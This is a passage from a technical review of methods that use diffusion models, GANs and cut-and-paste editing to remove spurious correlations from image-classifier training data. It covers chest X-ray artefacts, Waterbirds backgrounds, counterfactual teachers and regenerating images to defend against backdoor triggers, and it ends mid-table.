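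Kumar, Kriz and colleagues (2025), in *PRISM*, retrained a classifier. They adapted Stable Diffusion to CheXpert, a public collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays, using a text description of each X-ray. To remove tubes, wires and pacemakers, they changed the description from a patient "with lots of medical devices" to one "without medical devices". The software needed no mask or device classifier to guide it, and it discarded edits that didn't match the requested change closely enough.

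After Kumar and colleagues added edited images to the training set, accuracy rose from 0.80 to 0.88 for effusion, from 0.87 to 0.90 for an enlarged heart and from 0.86 to 0.88 for devices. But the edits changed diseases as well as devices, so the gains can't be credited to device removal alone. The test images also came from CheXpert, where effusion and devices tend to appear together, so a classifier could improve on them while still relying on the shortcut.

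Their sample images are more direct evidence. The original classifier still predicted devices after the software had removed them, probably because it had learned to infer devices from effusion. The retrained classifier correctly predicted none. But a few selected examples can't show how often this happens, and a test on real patients with effusion and no devices would be more convincing.

### Checking that an edit leaves the disease alone

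An edit can remove the disease along with the artefact. When Kumar and colleagues used their software to remove an enlarged heart, it also removed the pacemaker, though it left other tubes and wires in place. The generator had evidently learned to associate the two, which is what editors want to keep the classifier from doing. In other images, it rebuilt the anatomy behind a group of tubes incorrectly, or made the patient look more female while removing devices.

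Weng and colleagues warn that a generator trained on biased data may change signs of disease when it changes a device. They therefore trained the pacemaker detector only on patients with the disease, so that it couldn't use the disease to recognise pacemakers. The automatic mask also limits the damage, but it doesn't stop the generator from altering something important inside the masked area.

The risk of inpainting over a cancer depends on which class contains the artefact. Nauta and colleagues filled patches only in benign images, so they couldn't erase a cancer. Rulers are more common beside malignant lesions, where a fill could cover part of the cancer while the label remained "malignant". When Nauta and colleagues tested random inpainting, the largest drops in predicted malignancy often occurred in images where the fill covered part of the lesion. Alavi's calculation suggests that such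 mistakes can matter even at a rate of a few per cent if the dataset contains another shortcut.

Image quality scores can't show on their own that an artefact was inpainted correctly. *Diffusion Models in Medical Image Inpainting* (Mangussi, Santos and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 studies, 18 of which removed artefacts. Most of those 18 measured how closely the pixels or local structure of the filled image matched a reference. These scores are useful when researchers hide a known region and reconstruct it, but a real X-ray has no reference for the tissue behind a pacemaker. An image can also score highly despite a small error in the only part that matters.

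Doctors can check for such errors, which Jin and colleagues give as a reason to prefer editing data over changing the model, but they report no such review of their own images. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) does report one, for software that adds diseases to chest X-rays instead of removing artefacts. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 edited images without knowing which disease the software was meant to add. They judged 93% of the images realistic.

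Some realistic images contained changes that nobody had requested. An unrequested enlarged heart appeared in 35–50% of images for most of the other conditions, and in 92% of images with added fluid in the lungs, where it makes more medical sense. A reviewer asked only whether an X-ray looks real would have missed this problem, because an enlarged heart looks real. Cooke and colleagues also included no unedited X-rays for comparison, which they acknowledge may have made the realism scores too high.

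Training on the edited X-rays still improved the classifier. On test images from two collections, including the one used to train the classifier, AUC rose by 3–19% depending on the condition. On outside data, it rose by 1–11% for five of six conditions. But each edit was meant to add only one disease, and the new classifier tended to underestimate one disease when another was present. Cooke and colleagues suggest correcting this by adding several diseases to some images.

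In a useful review, doctors would therefore compare each edited image with the original and judge whether the diagnosis still holds and what else has changed. The review should cover both classes, since an error that occurs mainly in one can create a new correlation with the label. Reviewers also need the authority to reject an edit or change its label. Even then, Cooke and colleagues caution that generated X-rays may contain subtle changes that no human reader can see.

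## Giving objects new backgrounds by pasting or diffusion

When the spurious feature is an object's entire background, an editor has to replace it with a background from another image or one that a generative model produces.

### Cutting and pasting

Pasting requires a mask for each object and a way to fill the hole the object leaves. The masks can be rough: for AutoBackSwap, Roder and Schweighofer laid a 16 × 16 grid over 287 Waterbirds images, marked the cells that contained part of a bird, and trained a network to do the same for the rest of the training set. AutoBackSwap then resizes, shifts and rotates each bird and pastes it onto a filled-in background from another image.

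The software can roughly balance the backgrounds without labels for them by picking a class at random and then a background from an image of that class. Because most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, every bird gets a water background about half the time. Drawing from all backgrounds equally would give 74% land, because most of the images show landbirds, but the share would be the same for both classes. Drawing equally reached 93.1% accuracy in the worst group, compared with 93.8% when the software balanced the backgrounds using background labels. Making the background independent of the class therefore mattered much more than getting exactly half of each.

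Masks that were too small did more harm than masks that were too large. Worst-group accuracy fell sharply when the masks included only cells that lay entirely inside the bird, but barely changed when they included every cell with at least one pixel of bird. A mask that is too small probably leaves bills and feet in the background, where they end up beside a bird of the other class. The choice of fill mattered less, as using the image's average colour instead of a GAN lowered accuracy by only about 2 points.

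Roder and Schweighofer acknowledge that random placement can produce implausible scenes, such as a duck on a treetop. Their experiments can't show how much this matters for ordinary photographs, because all three benchmarks are synthetic. The Waterbirds test images are birds pasted onto backgrounds, so they resemble the edited training images. The other two benchmarks contain dogs and vehicles. On the vehicle benchmark, worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% with ordinary training to 87.2% with AutoBackSwap, but a test on unedited photographs would be more informative.

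### Recombining images without hand-made masks

Hosseini Noohdani, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Decompose-and-Compose*, obtain their masks from the attribution maps of an ordinary classifier. Their method, DaC, has five steps:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. From each batch of training images, select those with the lowest loss, which the classifier gets right with the most confidence. Most of these follow the shortcut.
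3. Compute an attribution map for each selected image and cover its pixels in steps of 20%, starting with the least important. The loss changes little at first, then climbs steeply once the cover reaches the pixels the classifier relies on. Split the image at the point where the climb begins.
4. Pair the image with a selected image from another class. Lay the important part of the first over the unimportant part of the second, and keep the first image's label.
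5. Retrain the classifier's last layer on the original and combined images.

The formula for a combined image is:

combined image = *M*₁ × image 1 + (1 − *M*₁)(1 − *M*₂) × image 2 + (1 − *M*₁)*M*₂ × average colour

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are 1 at the important pixels of each image and 0 elsewhere. The last term fills any hole left where the second image's object was. Combining a gull on a lake with a woodpecker in a forest gives a gull in a forest, with a plain patch where the woodpecker was. Because DaC always pairs images from different classes, an image with a woodpecker-shaped patch always has the label "waterbird", which a classifier could in principle exploit.

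DaC creates these combinations during training, but an editor could save a fixed set instead. The training images need no group labels, but Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues choose the settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation images, which therefore must be labeled by group.

### When the split picks the wrong part

Attribution maps score the object higher on some datasets and the spurious feature higher on others. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues found that on Waterbirds, an ordinary classifier's maps scored the birds higher on average than the backgrounds, despite the shortcut. Each image in Dominoes combines a photograph, which determines the label, with a handwritten digit that correlates with the label. On that dataset, the maps scored the digits higher.

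DaC therefore runs once assuming the important part is the object and once assuming it is the spurious feature, then keeps the version that does better on the validation images. For Dominoes, this meant swapping the two parts, and worst-group accuracy rose from 72.8% to 89.2%. MaskTune, an earlier method that always treats the important part as spurious, scored 65.8%.

DaC applies this choice to the whole dataset, so it can be wrong for individual images. If the maps highlight the lake behind a gull and the forest behind a woodpecker, DaC combines the lake with parts of the woodpecker and labels the result "waterbird". This trains the classifier to rely on the background.

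These errors are more common in images that the classifier finds difficult, so DaC selects images with a low loss. Hosseini Noohdani and colleagues also tried using every correctly classified image. This made little difference on Waterbirds, but it lowered worst-group accuracy from 81.9% to 76.1% on the CelebA faces and from 78.3% to 76.0% on MetaShift, whose training photographs show cats with sofas and beds, and dogs with benches and bikes.

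CelebA is a poor fit for DaC because the amount of hair correlates with the hair-colour label, and no mask can separate the amount of hair from the hair itself. Last-layer retraining (DFR) scored 88.3% on CelebA without editing any images.

### Steering a GAN

Before diffusion models became common, researchers used GANs to vary the scene. In *Generative Interventions for Causal Learning*, Mao, Cha and colleagues (2020) used BigGAN, which generates an image from a class name and a list of random numbers. Shifting BigGAN's internal values in certain directions changes the viewpoint or background in much the same way for every class. The researchers moved each image a random distance along one of 60 such directions, with the same procedure for every class so that the changes did not depend on the label.

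Without this steering, the generated images follow the correlations in the GAN's training data. A classifier trained only on steered images reached 45.1% accuracy on real ImageNet photographs, compared with 42.7% for one trained on the best unsteered set. Mao and colleagues also tested classifiers on ObjectNet, which shows objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints. Adding steered images to ImageNet raised a large network's accuracy from 37.4% to 39.2%, while adding unsteered ones lowered it to 36.4%.

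The method was less suitable for editing existing photographs because BigGAN could not reproduce them accurately enough. Mao and colleagues instead transferred the visual style of steered images onto the originals.

### Describing new scenes in words

Diffusion models can edit a real photograph to match a text prompt. *Diversify Your Vision Datasets with Automatic Diffusion-Based Augmentation* (Dunlap, Umino and colleagues, 2023) presents ALIA, a method that generates these prompts automatically. One model captions the training images, and GPT-4 condenses a sample of 200 captions into fewer than ten scene descriptions that don't mention the class, such as "near a lake". Stable Diffusion then edits the training images to match each description.

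Dunlap and colleagues identify three ways an edit can fail. The result can be unrecognisable, almost identical to the original, or so different that the animal no longer matches its label. They use CLIP to discard images that no longer show the right kind of subject, such as a bird. To catch the other failures, they discard any edit that a classifier trained on the original data labels with more than typical confidence for the predicted class. The edit probably changed too little if that prediction is correct, and probably damaged the animal if it is wrong.

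This confidence filter can reject useful images when the original classifier relies on a shortcut. For example, a gull successfully moved to a forest is the kind of image that should be added to the Waterbirds dataset. But a classifier that relies on the background may label it a landbird with high confidence, so the filter would discard it.

On wildlife camera photographs from new locations, ALIA raised accuracy from 67.5% to 84.9%, a larger gain than came from adding the same number of real images from other locations. ALIA had an advantage in this comparison because its prompts came from photographs of the test locations without animals. On a dataset of 200 bird species, traditional augmentation outperformed ALIA after Dunlap and colleagues found a bug and reran the experiments, according to the notes to their code.

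*Controlled Training Data Generation with Diffusion Models* (2024) criticises ALIA for not revising its prompts in response to the images they produce or to the classifier's mistakes. A prompt that yields useless edits will therefore keep yielding them.

### Keeping the background and repainting the object

An editor can also create a mismatch by leaving the lake alone and replacing the gull with a landbird. Yazdan Parast and colleagues' method, called Diffusion Driven Balancing in *DDB: Diffusion Driven Balancing to Address Spurious Correlations* (2025), does this as follows:

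1. For each class, collect 20 to 40 images from its rare group, such as landbirds on water. These can come from validation images with group labels or from training images that the original classifier finds difficult.
2. Use them to learn a new text token for the class. The token works like an extra word in the image generator's vocabulary. Training adjusts only the numbers that represent the word, until prompts that include it help the generator reproduce the collected images.
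3. Select the training images with the lowest loss and mask the object in each.
4. Have Stable Diffusion repaint the masked region using a prompt that contains the other class's token, and change the label to match.
5. Discard poor results and retrain the classifier, giving extra weight to the new images.

Using rare-group images in step 1 helps when masks are imperfect. If a mask includes some of the lake around a gull, the generator has to repaint that part too. It is more likely to paint water there with a token learned from landbirds on water than with one learned from landbirds in forests.

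Two scores from the original classifier determine which results to discard. The first is the probability of the old class. If a repainted gull still gets at least the average waterbird score, the edit probably failed. The second, computed with a method called integrated gradients, adds up how much the changes inside the mask contribute to the prediction of the new class. A low score suggests that something other than the new object changed the prediction.

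Filtering out poor edits raised worst-group accuracy from 91.3% to 93.0% on Waterbirds and from 81.7% to 85.8% on CelebA. On MetaShift, the filter removed 299 of the 400 dogs repainted as cats, mainly because many of the original dogs were too small or not in the picture. The filter may also remove good images, since a classifier that relies on water can give a high waterbird score to a well-painted landbird on a lake.

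The learned token also seems to help, but by an inconsistent amount. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 88.9% without it, and 90.5%, 89.9%, 93.0% and 90.3% with tokens learned from 10, 20, 30 and 40 images. The reported spread of 0.1 points around the main result of 93.0% covers only repeated runs of the final retraining. Learning the token again from different images might change the result by much more.

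*Focusing Image Generation to Mitigate Spurious Correlations* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2024) uses the classifier's mistakes to choose which part of an image to keep. If the classifier mistakes a dog on a bed for a cat, an attribution map for the wrong answer may highlight the bed. The method keeps that region and generates a dog in the rest of the image. It needs no group labels for training, and it raised worst-group accuracy from 62.2% to 75.3% on MetaShift and from 68.8% to 77.9% on Waterbirds. Editing the same images without a mask reached only 68.8% on MetaShift and 73.5% on Waterbirds.

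### Training on several versions of the same object

Adding edited images to the training set encourages a classifier to ignore the background, but only indirectly, through the images' labels. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav add a training stage that directly compares different versions of the same object.

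One method masks the object with Grounding DINO and Segment Anything, then uses the diffusion model FLUX.1-Fill to repaint everything else. For the Waterbirds dataset, it makes four versions of each image, one each with an ocean, a misty lake, a rocky mountain and a forest floor as the background. It then pastes the original bird back in, using a slightly smaller mask with blurred edges.

If the dataset keeps each original image and adds two versions of the bird on water and two on land, about 59% of waterbird images and 41% of landbird images have a water background. The correlation between bird type and background is then much weaker but still present.

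The next stage trains the encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers. For each of *B* objects in a batch, the software picks two of the four versions, which gives 2*B* images. Training rewards the encoder for making each image's numbers more similar to those of its partner than to those of the other images. This is called a contrastive loss:

*L* = −(1/2*B*) Σₘ log [ exp(sim(*z*ₘ, *z*ₚ₍ₘ₎)/*τ*) / Σₙ≠ₘ exp(sim(*z*ₘ, *z*ₙ)/*τ*) ]

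Here *z*ₘ is the list of numbers that a small extra network produces from the encoder's output for image *m*, and *p*(*m*) is the partner of image *m*. The function sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The constant *τ*, set to 0.2, controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose a batch contains a gull and a woodpecker, each shown once on the ocean and once in a forest. If the encoder represents only the background, the gull on the ocean has a similarity of 0 to the gull in the forest and 1 to the woodpecker on the ocean, and the loss is log(2 + *e*⁵), or about 5.01. If the encoder represents only the bird, the similarity is 1 to the gull in the forest and 0 to both woodpeckers, and the loss falls to about 0.01.

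Real batches give a less consistent signal. One in three pairs combines two water scenes or two land scenes, so an encoder that recognises water can still match the two images. Both versions also show the same bird in the same pose, so an encoder can match them by the bird's outline without learning what distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. It has to learn that from the labels in the next stage.

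That stage fine-tunes the network for six epochs (passes through the data), weighting all groups equally for the first two and then using GroupDRO. The early layers change more slowly than the final one to preserve what the encoder has learned.

### What the generated images add

The table gives the worst-group accuracy percentages that Yadav and colleagues reported. The bracketed figures are those Yazdan Parast and colleagues reported for their own method.

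| Method | Group labels | Waterbirds | MetaShift | NICO++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 70.8 | 61.3 | 74.9 |
| GroupDRO | Training and validation | 91.6 | 67.1 | 76.1 |
| DFR | Validation, also used to fit the last layer | 92.3 | 72.8 | 87.3 |
| DaC | Validation | 92.4 | 78.3 | 84.9 |
| Diffusion Driven Balancing | Validation | 88.4 (93.0) | 78.2 (81.2) | 80.9 |
| Yadav and colleagues | Training and validation | 92.5 | 81.7 | 87.4 |

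On Waterbirds, the new method leads DFR, which generates no images, by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between runs. Its lead over Diffusion Driven Balancing, an older method that needs no group labels for the training images, depends on which figure one uses for that method.

Yadav and colleagues' ablations, which removed one component at a time, suggest that the generated images alone help little on Waterbirds. Without the contrastive stage, worst-group accuracy fell to 89.6%, below the 91.6% listed for GroupDRO without any generated images. This comparison is rough because the training settings may differ. Using the same learning rate for every layer lowered accuracy more, to 85.8%. Yadav and colleagues did not report a run with contrastive training on ordinary crops and colour changes, which would show whether the new backgrounds caused the gain.

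The case for generating images is stronger on MetaShift. None of its training cats appear with a bench or bike, and none of its training dogs with a bed or sofa, so there are no mismatched images to reweight. The test images show both animals with shelves, a context absent from training. DFR is 8.9 points behind the new method, and DaC also beats DFR by only recombining existing images. The ranking among the editing methods is less certain because the test set has only 201 cats and 259 dogs, so the half-point gap between 81.7% and Diffusion Driven Balancing's own 81.2% amounts to about one image.

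The NICO++ test uses only foxes and wolves from the larger dataset. Both animals appear in all four training contexts, though grass appears in 45% of fox images and 22% of wolf images. The test images show them in autumn scenes and dim light, so this is mainly a test of unfamiliar conditions. DFR and the new method are effectively tied, with a spread of almost 4 points between runs.

Where the training set contains exceptions to the shortcut and somebody has labelled the groups, DFR is therefore a cheaper method to try first.

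### How new backgrounds go wrong

Generators can damage the object they are supposed to preserve. ALIA edits the whole image, so it can change a bird's plumage along with its surroundings. A mask protects most of the bird, but the generator can still change the outermost pixels. Yadav and colleagues paste the bird back through a smaller mask, which hides the seam but lets the generator repaint the bird's edge. Thin parts such as bills and legs lie mostly within that edge, and they help distinguish waterbirds from landbirds.

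Yadav and colleagues' object detector check evidently rejected no images on Waterbirds, since their final training set is exactly five times the size of the original. This is unsurprising, because the software had just pasted the original bird back in. Detecting a bird also doesn't show whether its feet are intact or whether it is floating above the ground.

Prompts can also fail to vary the feature that causes the shortcut. The four Waterbirds prompts work because somebody already knew that water and land were the problem. ALIA finds scenes automatically, but it can vary only what appears in the captions, which are unlikely to include camera noise or a faint watermark. Many of the real wildlife photographs had watermarks or timestamps, while images generated from text alone usually didn't, so Dunlap and colleagues cropped the top and bottom of every image to remove this difference.

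The generator may even restore the correlation that the editor wants to break. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction* (2026) points out that inpainting methods learn the correlations between conditions and outputs in their training data, including spurious ones. A model trained mostly on images of ducks on ponds might add a pond when prompted to generate a forest around a duck.

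*Spurious Correlations in Diffusion Models and How to Fix Them* (Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) shows that standard diffusion models fail to treat attributes as independent even when the training data include every combination. The problem is much worse when some combinations are missing, which is when someone editing a dataset most needs generated images. The effect is reliable enough that *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) uses it to generate images that follow a dataset's bias, as input to other debiasing methods.

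A generator pretrained on a large, varied collection should be less affected by the dataset's bias than one trained only on that dataset, but it may not produce the background its prompt describes. An editor can check the finished images by covering the object in each with a rectangle of fixed size and training a classifier on what remains. If the classifier predicts the label on new images better than chance, the backgrounds probably still contain a clue to the class.

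## Generating variants when nobody has located the shortcut

Two kinds of edits work even when nobody knows where the spurious feature is. The first changes whatever a trained classifier responds to. The second regenerates every image with a model that tends to leave out small, inconspicuous marks.

### Changing an image until the prediction flips

Suppose a classifier trained on Waterbirds relies on the background. If a generator changes a photograph of a gull just enough for the classifier to label it "landbird", it will probably turn the lake into trees and leave the bird unchanged. The edit reveals the shortcut, and the new image can be added to the training set, still labelled "waterbird".

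Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write the usual form of this search as:

minimise *d*(*x*, *x*′) subject to *f*(*x*′) < 0 and *x*′ ∈ *M*

Here *x* is the original image, *x*′ the edited one and *d* the distance between them. The classifier's score *f* is positive for the original class, and *M* is the set of realistic images.

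The smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction is often useless, because it can be a faint pattern that exploits a quirk of the network and means nothing to a person. Smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE) therefore trains a second classifier to imitate the original but respond more smoothly, and follows the second classifier's gradients through a diffusion model. At each step it restores parts of the original image to keep the edit small. If it makes a second counterfactual from the same image, it blocks the changes used in the first, so the search has to find another feature.

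### Retraining with a teacher's feedback

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, use SCE in a training loop called counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD):

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way.
2. For each training image, generate a counterfactual that the classifier assigns to another class.
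3. Have a teacher compare the two images and decide whether the relevant feature has changed.
4. If it hasn't, add the counterfactual to the training set with the original label.
5. Retrain the classifier, and repeat if necessary.

The CFKD teacher only has to say whether the gull is still a waterbird, whereas CAIPI, the earlier human-feedback method, requires a person to mark the irrelevant parts of an image.

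If the gull has become a woodpecker, the classifier was right to change its prediction. According to the paper's text, such images are added to the training set with their new label, but its algorithm adds only images whose true class has not changed. Delzer and Bender discard images whose true class has changed because they usually belong to groups that are already large.

Using the shortcut would raise accuracy on validation images, so the stopping point in CFKD is instead based on how often the teacher agrees that a counterfactual made from a validation image belongs to the new class. This share should rise as the classifier stops using the shortcut.

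### Four kinds of teacher

Bender, Delzer and colleagues compared teachers on Square, a set of synthetic images in which the label depends on the brightness of a small square and correlates with the brightness of the background. The oracle teacher was a classifier trained on data without the background correlation. The human teacher looked at pairs of images and chose which counterfactuals to keep. The mask teacher used the square's location to check whether the pixels had changed more inside the square or outside it. The random teacher kept or discarded each counterfactual with equal probability.

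After one round, the oracle, human and mask teachers had all improved the classifier, with the oracle improving it most. The random teacher had reduced its performance to chance level.

The random teacher is the essential control because extra images might help regardless of what the teacher decides. But it made results worse by accepting wrongly labelled images, which shows that bad feedback is harmful, not that extra images are useless without feedback. A separate comparison tests whether extra images help on their own, using the same diffusion model to vary the training images with no guidance from the classifier.

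The table gives average group accuracy, the mean of the four groups' accuracies. The last column shows the best result among four methods that don't generate images, including GroupDRO and DFR.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Ordinary training | Unguided variation | CFKD | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Background brightness | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 | 78.6 |
| Smiling faces | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 |
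| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 77.5 |
| Tissue slides with or without cancer | Hospital | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| Ovarian follicles | Follicle size | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 | 79.8 |

The first four datasets had 1,000 images each, and the spurious feature matched the label in 98% of them. Bender, Delzer and colleagues point out that the other methods received perfect group labels while CFKD received none. However, CFKD had an oracle trained on data free of the correlation, and anyone who has such data could use the oracle as the classifier. The table therefore shows what CFKD can achieve with a nearly perfect teacher. A human teacher was tested only on Square, where the right answer is obvious.

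The follicle images come from toxicity tests on rats, and size is a natural shortcut in them. A follicle counts as growing if it has extra layers of cells, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. A mask cannot separate a follicle from its size, but a generator can shrink or enlarge the follicle. In the examples shown, the edits changed the follicle's size before the correction and its inner cells afterwards.

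CFKD can also work when the training set has no exceptions to the shortcut, because it creates them. On the Square dataset, its accuracy hardly changed even when the background always matched the label.

CFKD's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of generator. With FastDiME, the method that removed pacemakers from X-rays, CFKD still reached 88.1% on Square, but accuracy on the tissue slides fell from 55.3% to 50.8%.

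A later comparison by Delzer and Bender ranked CFKD first in six of nine settings. The two papers share both authors and many identical scores, so the comparison is not independent confirmation. CFKD clearly failed on a version of the tissue slides in which only one of the four groups was rare. Average group accuracy stayed at 75.4%, but worst-group accuracy fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. CFKD's lead on the follicles also looks less secure. DFR scored 82.7% there, compared with 73.3% in the earlier paper, which put it only 1.2 points behind CFKD on a test set of about 150 images.

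### Editing along separate directions

SCE produces about one counterfactual every 50 seconds, because each step of its search has to go forwards and backwards through the diffusion model. Delzer and Bender generated four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images, which would take more than two days at that rate.

Bender and Morik (2026), in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders*, replace the search with a single calculation. Their system, DiDAE, takes the numbers *z* that a pretrained encoder such as CLIP produces for an image. It moves *z* along a direction *v* that is meant to represent one attribute, such as hair colour, and a diffusion model turns the result back into an image:

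*z*′ = *z* + *δv*

To choose the step size *δ*, DiDAE approximates the classifier with a linear score *w*·*z*, whose sign gives the class. The step *δ* = −2(*w*·*z*)/(*w*·*v*) negates the score. If the score is 3 and each unit of movement along *v* lowers it by 2, a step of 3 takes it to −3.

When a direction barely affects the score, *w*·*v* is close to zero and the step becomes very large, so the decoder receives values unlike those of any real image. The October 2026 version, which Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, keeps each attribute within the range found in real images. Some edits then fail to flip the prediction, and the software discards them. The new version also reconstructs the unedited parts of an image more accurately.

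The table compares the October version with SCE. Gain is how much of the gap between the original average group accuracy and 100% the correction closes, so raising accuracy from 50% to 80% is a Gain of 60%.

| Dataset | Images per second, SCE | Images per second, DiDAE | Gain, SCE | Gain, DiDAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.02 | 47.8 | 90.6% | 77.0% |
| Blond hair | 0.02 | 14.3 | 23.4% | 35.5% |
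| Tissue slides | 0.02 | 0.35 | 22.2% | 35.0% |

DiDAE is about 2,400 times as fast on Square but only 17 times as fast on the tissue slides. Its lead in Gain on the slides is uncertain, because its score varied by about 10 points between runs and SCE had only one run. The January version made up to 64 images a second, but its Gain was slightly below SCE's on both datasets tested with classifiers trained from scratch.

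The directions can come from labelled attributes or from patterns in unlabelled images. On Square, directions found without labels worked almost as well as those found with labels, with a Gain of 78.2% against 79.2% in the same run. The hair-colour experiment used CelebA's attribute labels, which include gender, so it doesn't show that DiDAE can repair that classifier when nobody has named the shortcut.

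Once DiDAE has found a spurious direction, one could delete it from the encoder's output instead of editing images. Bender, Kunz and colleagues tried this with linear classifiers trained on that output. Deletion gave a Gain of 22.6% on hair colour, compared with 70.6% for training on edited images. Their explanation is that the encoder stores the same attribute in several directions, and editing an image changes all of them together.

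### When one direction mixes two attributes

A classifier that has learned to associate blond hair with women responds to both hair colour and gender, so the most direct way to flip its answer is to change both. An older type of diffusion autoencoder does this, and can turn a blond woman into a dark-haired man. The teacher discards the image because the hair colour has changed, so the training set still lacks the necessary image of a blond man.

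Editing the two attributes separately can produce that blond man, but it flips fewer predictions. If only the gender changes, the hair is still evidence for the original class, and the classifier gives the two classes nearly equal probability. The best of DiDAE's attempts flipped the prediction convincingly for 58.9% of the face images, compared with 96.5% for SCE. SCE often flipped predictions with mask-like shapes and textures that don't belong on a face, which may be why its Gain was lower.

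Separate directions also reduce the teacher's work. With 10 directions, three classifiers and 100 counterfactuals for each combination, judging every image individually takes 3,000 decisions. DiDAE can instead group the images by direction, so the teacher makes one decision per group, or 10 in total.

Judging images in groups saves the teacher effort, but it works only if each direction changes a single feature. On Square it did not lower the Gain, but on the faces the Gain fell from 32.7% to 20.9% because the directions were less cleanly separated. If a "gender" direction also darkens some people's hair, approving the whole group adds dark-haired people labelled "blond", while rejecting it discards the useful images too.

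### Searching thousands of directions

Bender, Kunz and colleagues also used DiDAE to look for unknown shortcuts in a public collection of 6,144 directions learned from CLIP. The software selects directions that seem to influence the classifier and makes the edits. It then counts the edits that both change the real classifier's prediction and shift the attribute as intended.

Checking the finished images ruled out many of the predicted flips. In a test with a planted shortcut that linked water jets to fireboats, the water-jet direction had 444 predicted flips, of which 92 were confirmed, the most of any direction. Another direction had 309 predicted flips, of which only four were confirmed.

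In ordinary photographs of freight and passenger railway cars, the search revealed that the classifier used rail tracks as evidence for freight cars, a shortcut nobody had reported. One round of CFKD raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%. The original classifier left little to repair, since it misclassified only two of 45 test images with tracks. Many of the edits rearranged the whole scene instead of just adding rails, so other changes may have helped flip the classifier's predictions. One of the researchers served as the teacher and decided which directions were spurious.

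### What the teacher and the classifier can miss

The quality of the feedback depends on the teacher's knowledge. Almost anyone can tell whether a face is still smiling, but it may take a pathologist to judge whether an edited tissue slide still shows cancer, and the generator may have produced tissue that no pathologist has seen. A teacher who wrongly believes that large follicles are growing ones would accept a change in size as a real change of class. The images that could correct the classifier would then never reach the training set, yet the measured agreement between teacher and classifier would still be very high.

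Counterfactuals also reveal only what the current classifier uses. After retraining, it may switch to a shortcut that had little influence before, and exposing that shortcut would take another round of counterfactuals. For the same reason, images made to correct one network may not cover the shortcuts of another. This weakens a practical advantage of an edited dataset, which is that any model can be trained on it.

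### Regenerating every image

The other route is to edit the whole dataset without identifying what a classifier relies on. Researchers have tested it mainly against backdoors, which are shortcuts that an attacker plants. The attacker adds a pattern, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives them a wrong label. The trained classifier then gives that label to any image that contains the trigger.

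Struppek, Hentschel and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Diffusion-Based Image Variations for Robust Training on Poisoned Data*, defend against this in three steps:

1. Train a first classifier on the original images, even though it may learn the backdoor.
2. Use a general-purpose diffusion model to make a new version of every image, guided only by the image's content, and match its overall colours to the original.
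3. Train a second classifier on the new images alone, using both their labels and the first classifier's predictions.

The predictions are needed because regeneration can remove a trigger but not the wrong label. A regenerated image of a dog may still be labelled "cat". If the trigger is gone, the first classifier will usually classify the image as a dog, which counteracts the wrong label.

Struppek and colleagues tested five triggers on ImageNet subsets with 10 and 100 classes. For four of them, the share of triggered test images that received the attacker's label fell from at least 91% to between 0.4% and 4%. Accuracy on clean images fell by 0.6 to 3 percentage points.

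The fifth trigger was a picture blended faintly across the whole image. The attack's success rate fell from 85% to 19% with 10 classes, but rose from 80% to 84% with 100 classes. Struppek and colleagues suggest that the diffusion model reproduced parts of such a large pattern. Some brightly coloured patches survived too.

Their additional results suggest that the first classifier also contributed to the problem. When they trained the second classifier on the labels alone, the blended trigger succeeded only 4% of the time with 10 classes and 2% with 100. The first classifier had probably responded to remnants of the pattern and passed the backdoor on through its predictions. Leaving out those predictions is not a good general solution. With 100 classes, two of the other triggers then succeeded more than 60% of the time, and accuracy after training on unpoisoned data fell from about 74% to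 54%.

Regeneration took just under a second per image, or about 11 days for a million images on the same hardware. *DataElixir* (2023), which also uses diffusion models to clean poisoned datasets, justifies this kind of computing time on the grounds that one cleaned dataset can be used for any number of training runs. Every image goes through the same model, so edit traces should not distinguish the classes. Struppek and colleagues caution that medical images may need a diffusion model with more medical knowledge, but they did not test one.

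A method that removes triggers may not remove ordinary shortcuts. Attackers usually make triggers inconspicuous, so a model that reproduces the main content of a picture is unlikely to keep them. It would probably keep a lake behind a gull, because the lake is part of the main content. The unguided variations in the CFKD experiments fit this explanation, although they came from a different diffusion model: they helped most with the small copyright tag and didn't help with gender, hospital or follicle size.

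## When the edits become a new shortcut

Editing software leaves traces in images, such as a seam around a pasted bird, an unusually smooth patch of skin or a faint pattern that only a computer can detect. A trace becomes a new shortcut when it helps a classifier predict the label, either alone or together with the spurious feature.

If an editor adds only generated images of waterbirds on land, every generated image shows a waterbird, and a model can learn to predict "waterbird" from signs that an image was generated. Adding generated images until all groups are the same size makes this problem harder to see but doesn't remove it. The table shows the Waterbirds training set after an editor has generated enough images to bring all four groups to 3,498, the size of the largest.

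| | Real, land | Real, water | Generated, land | Generated, water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 0 | 3,314 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 3,442 | 2,441 |

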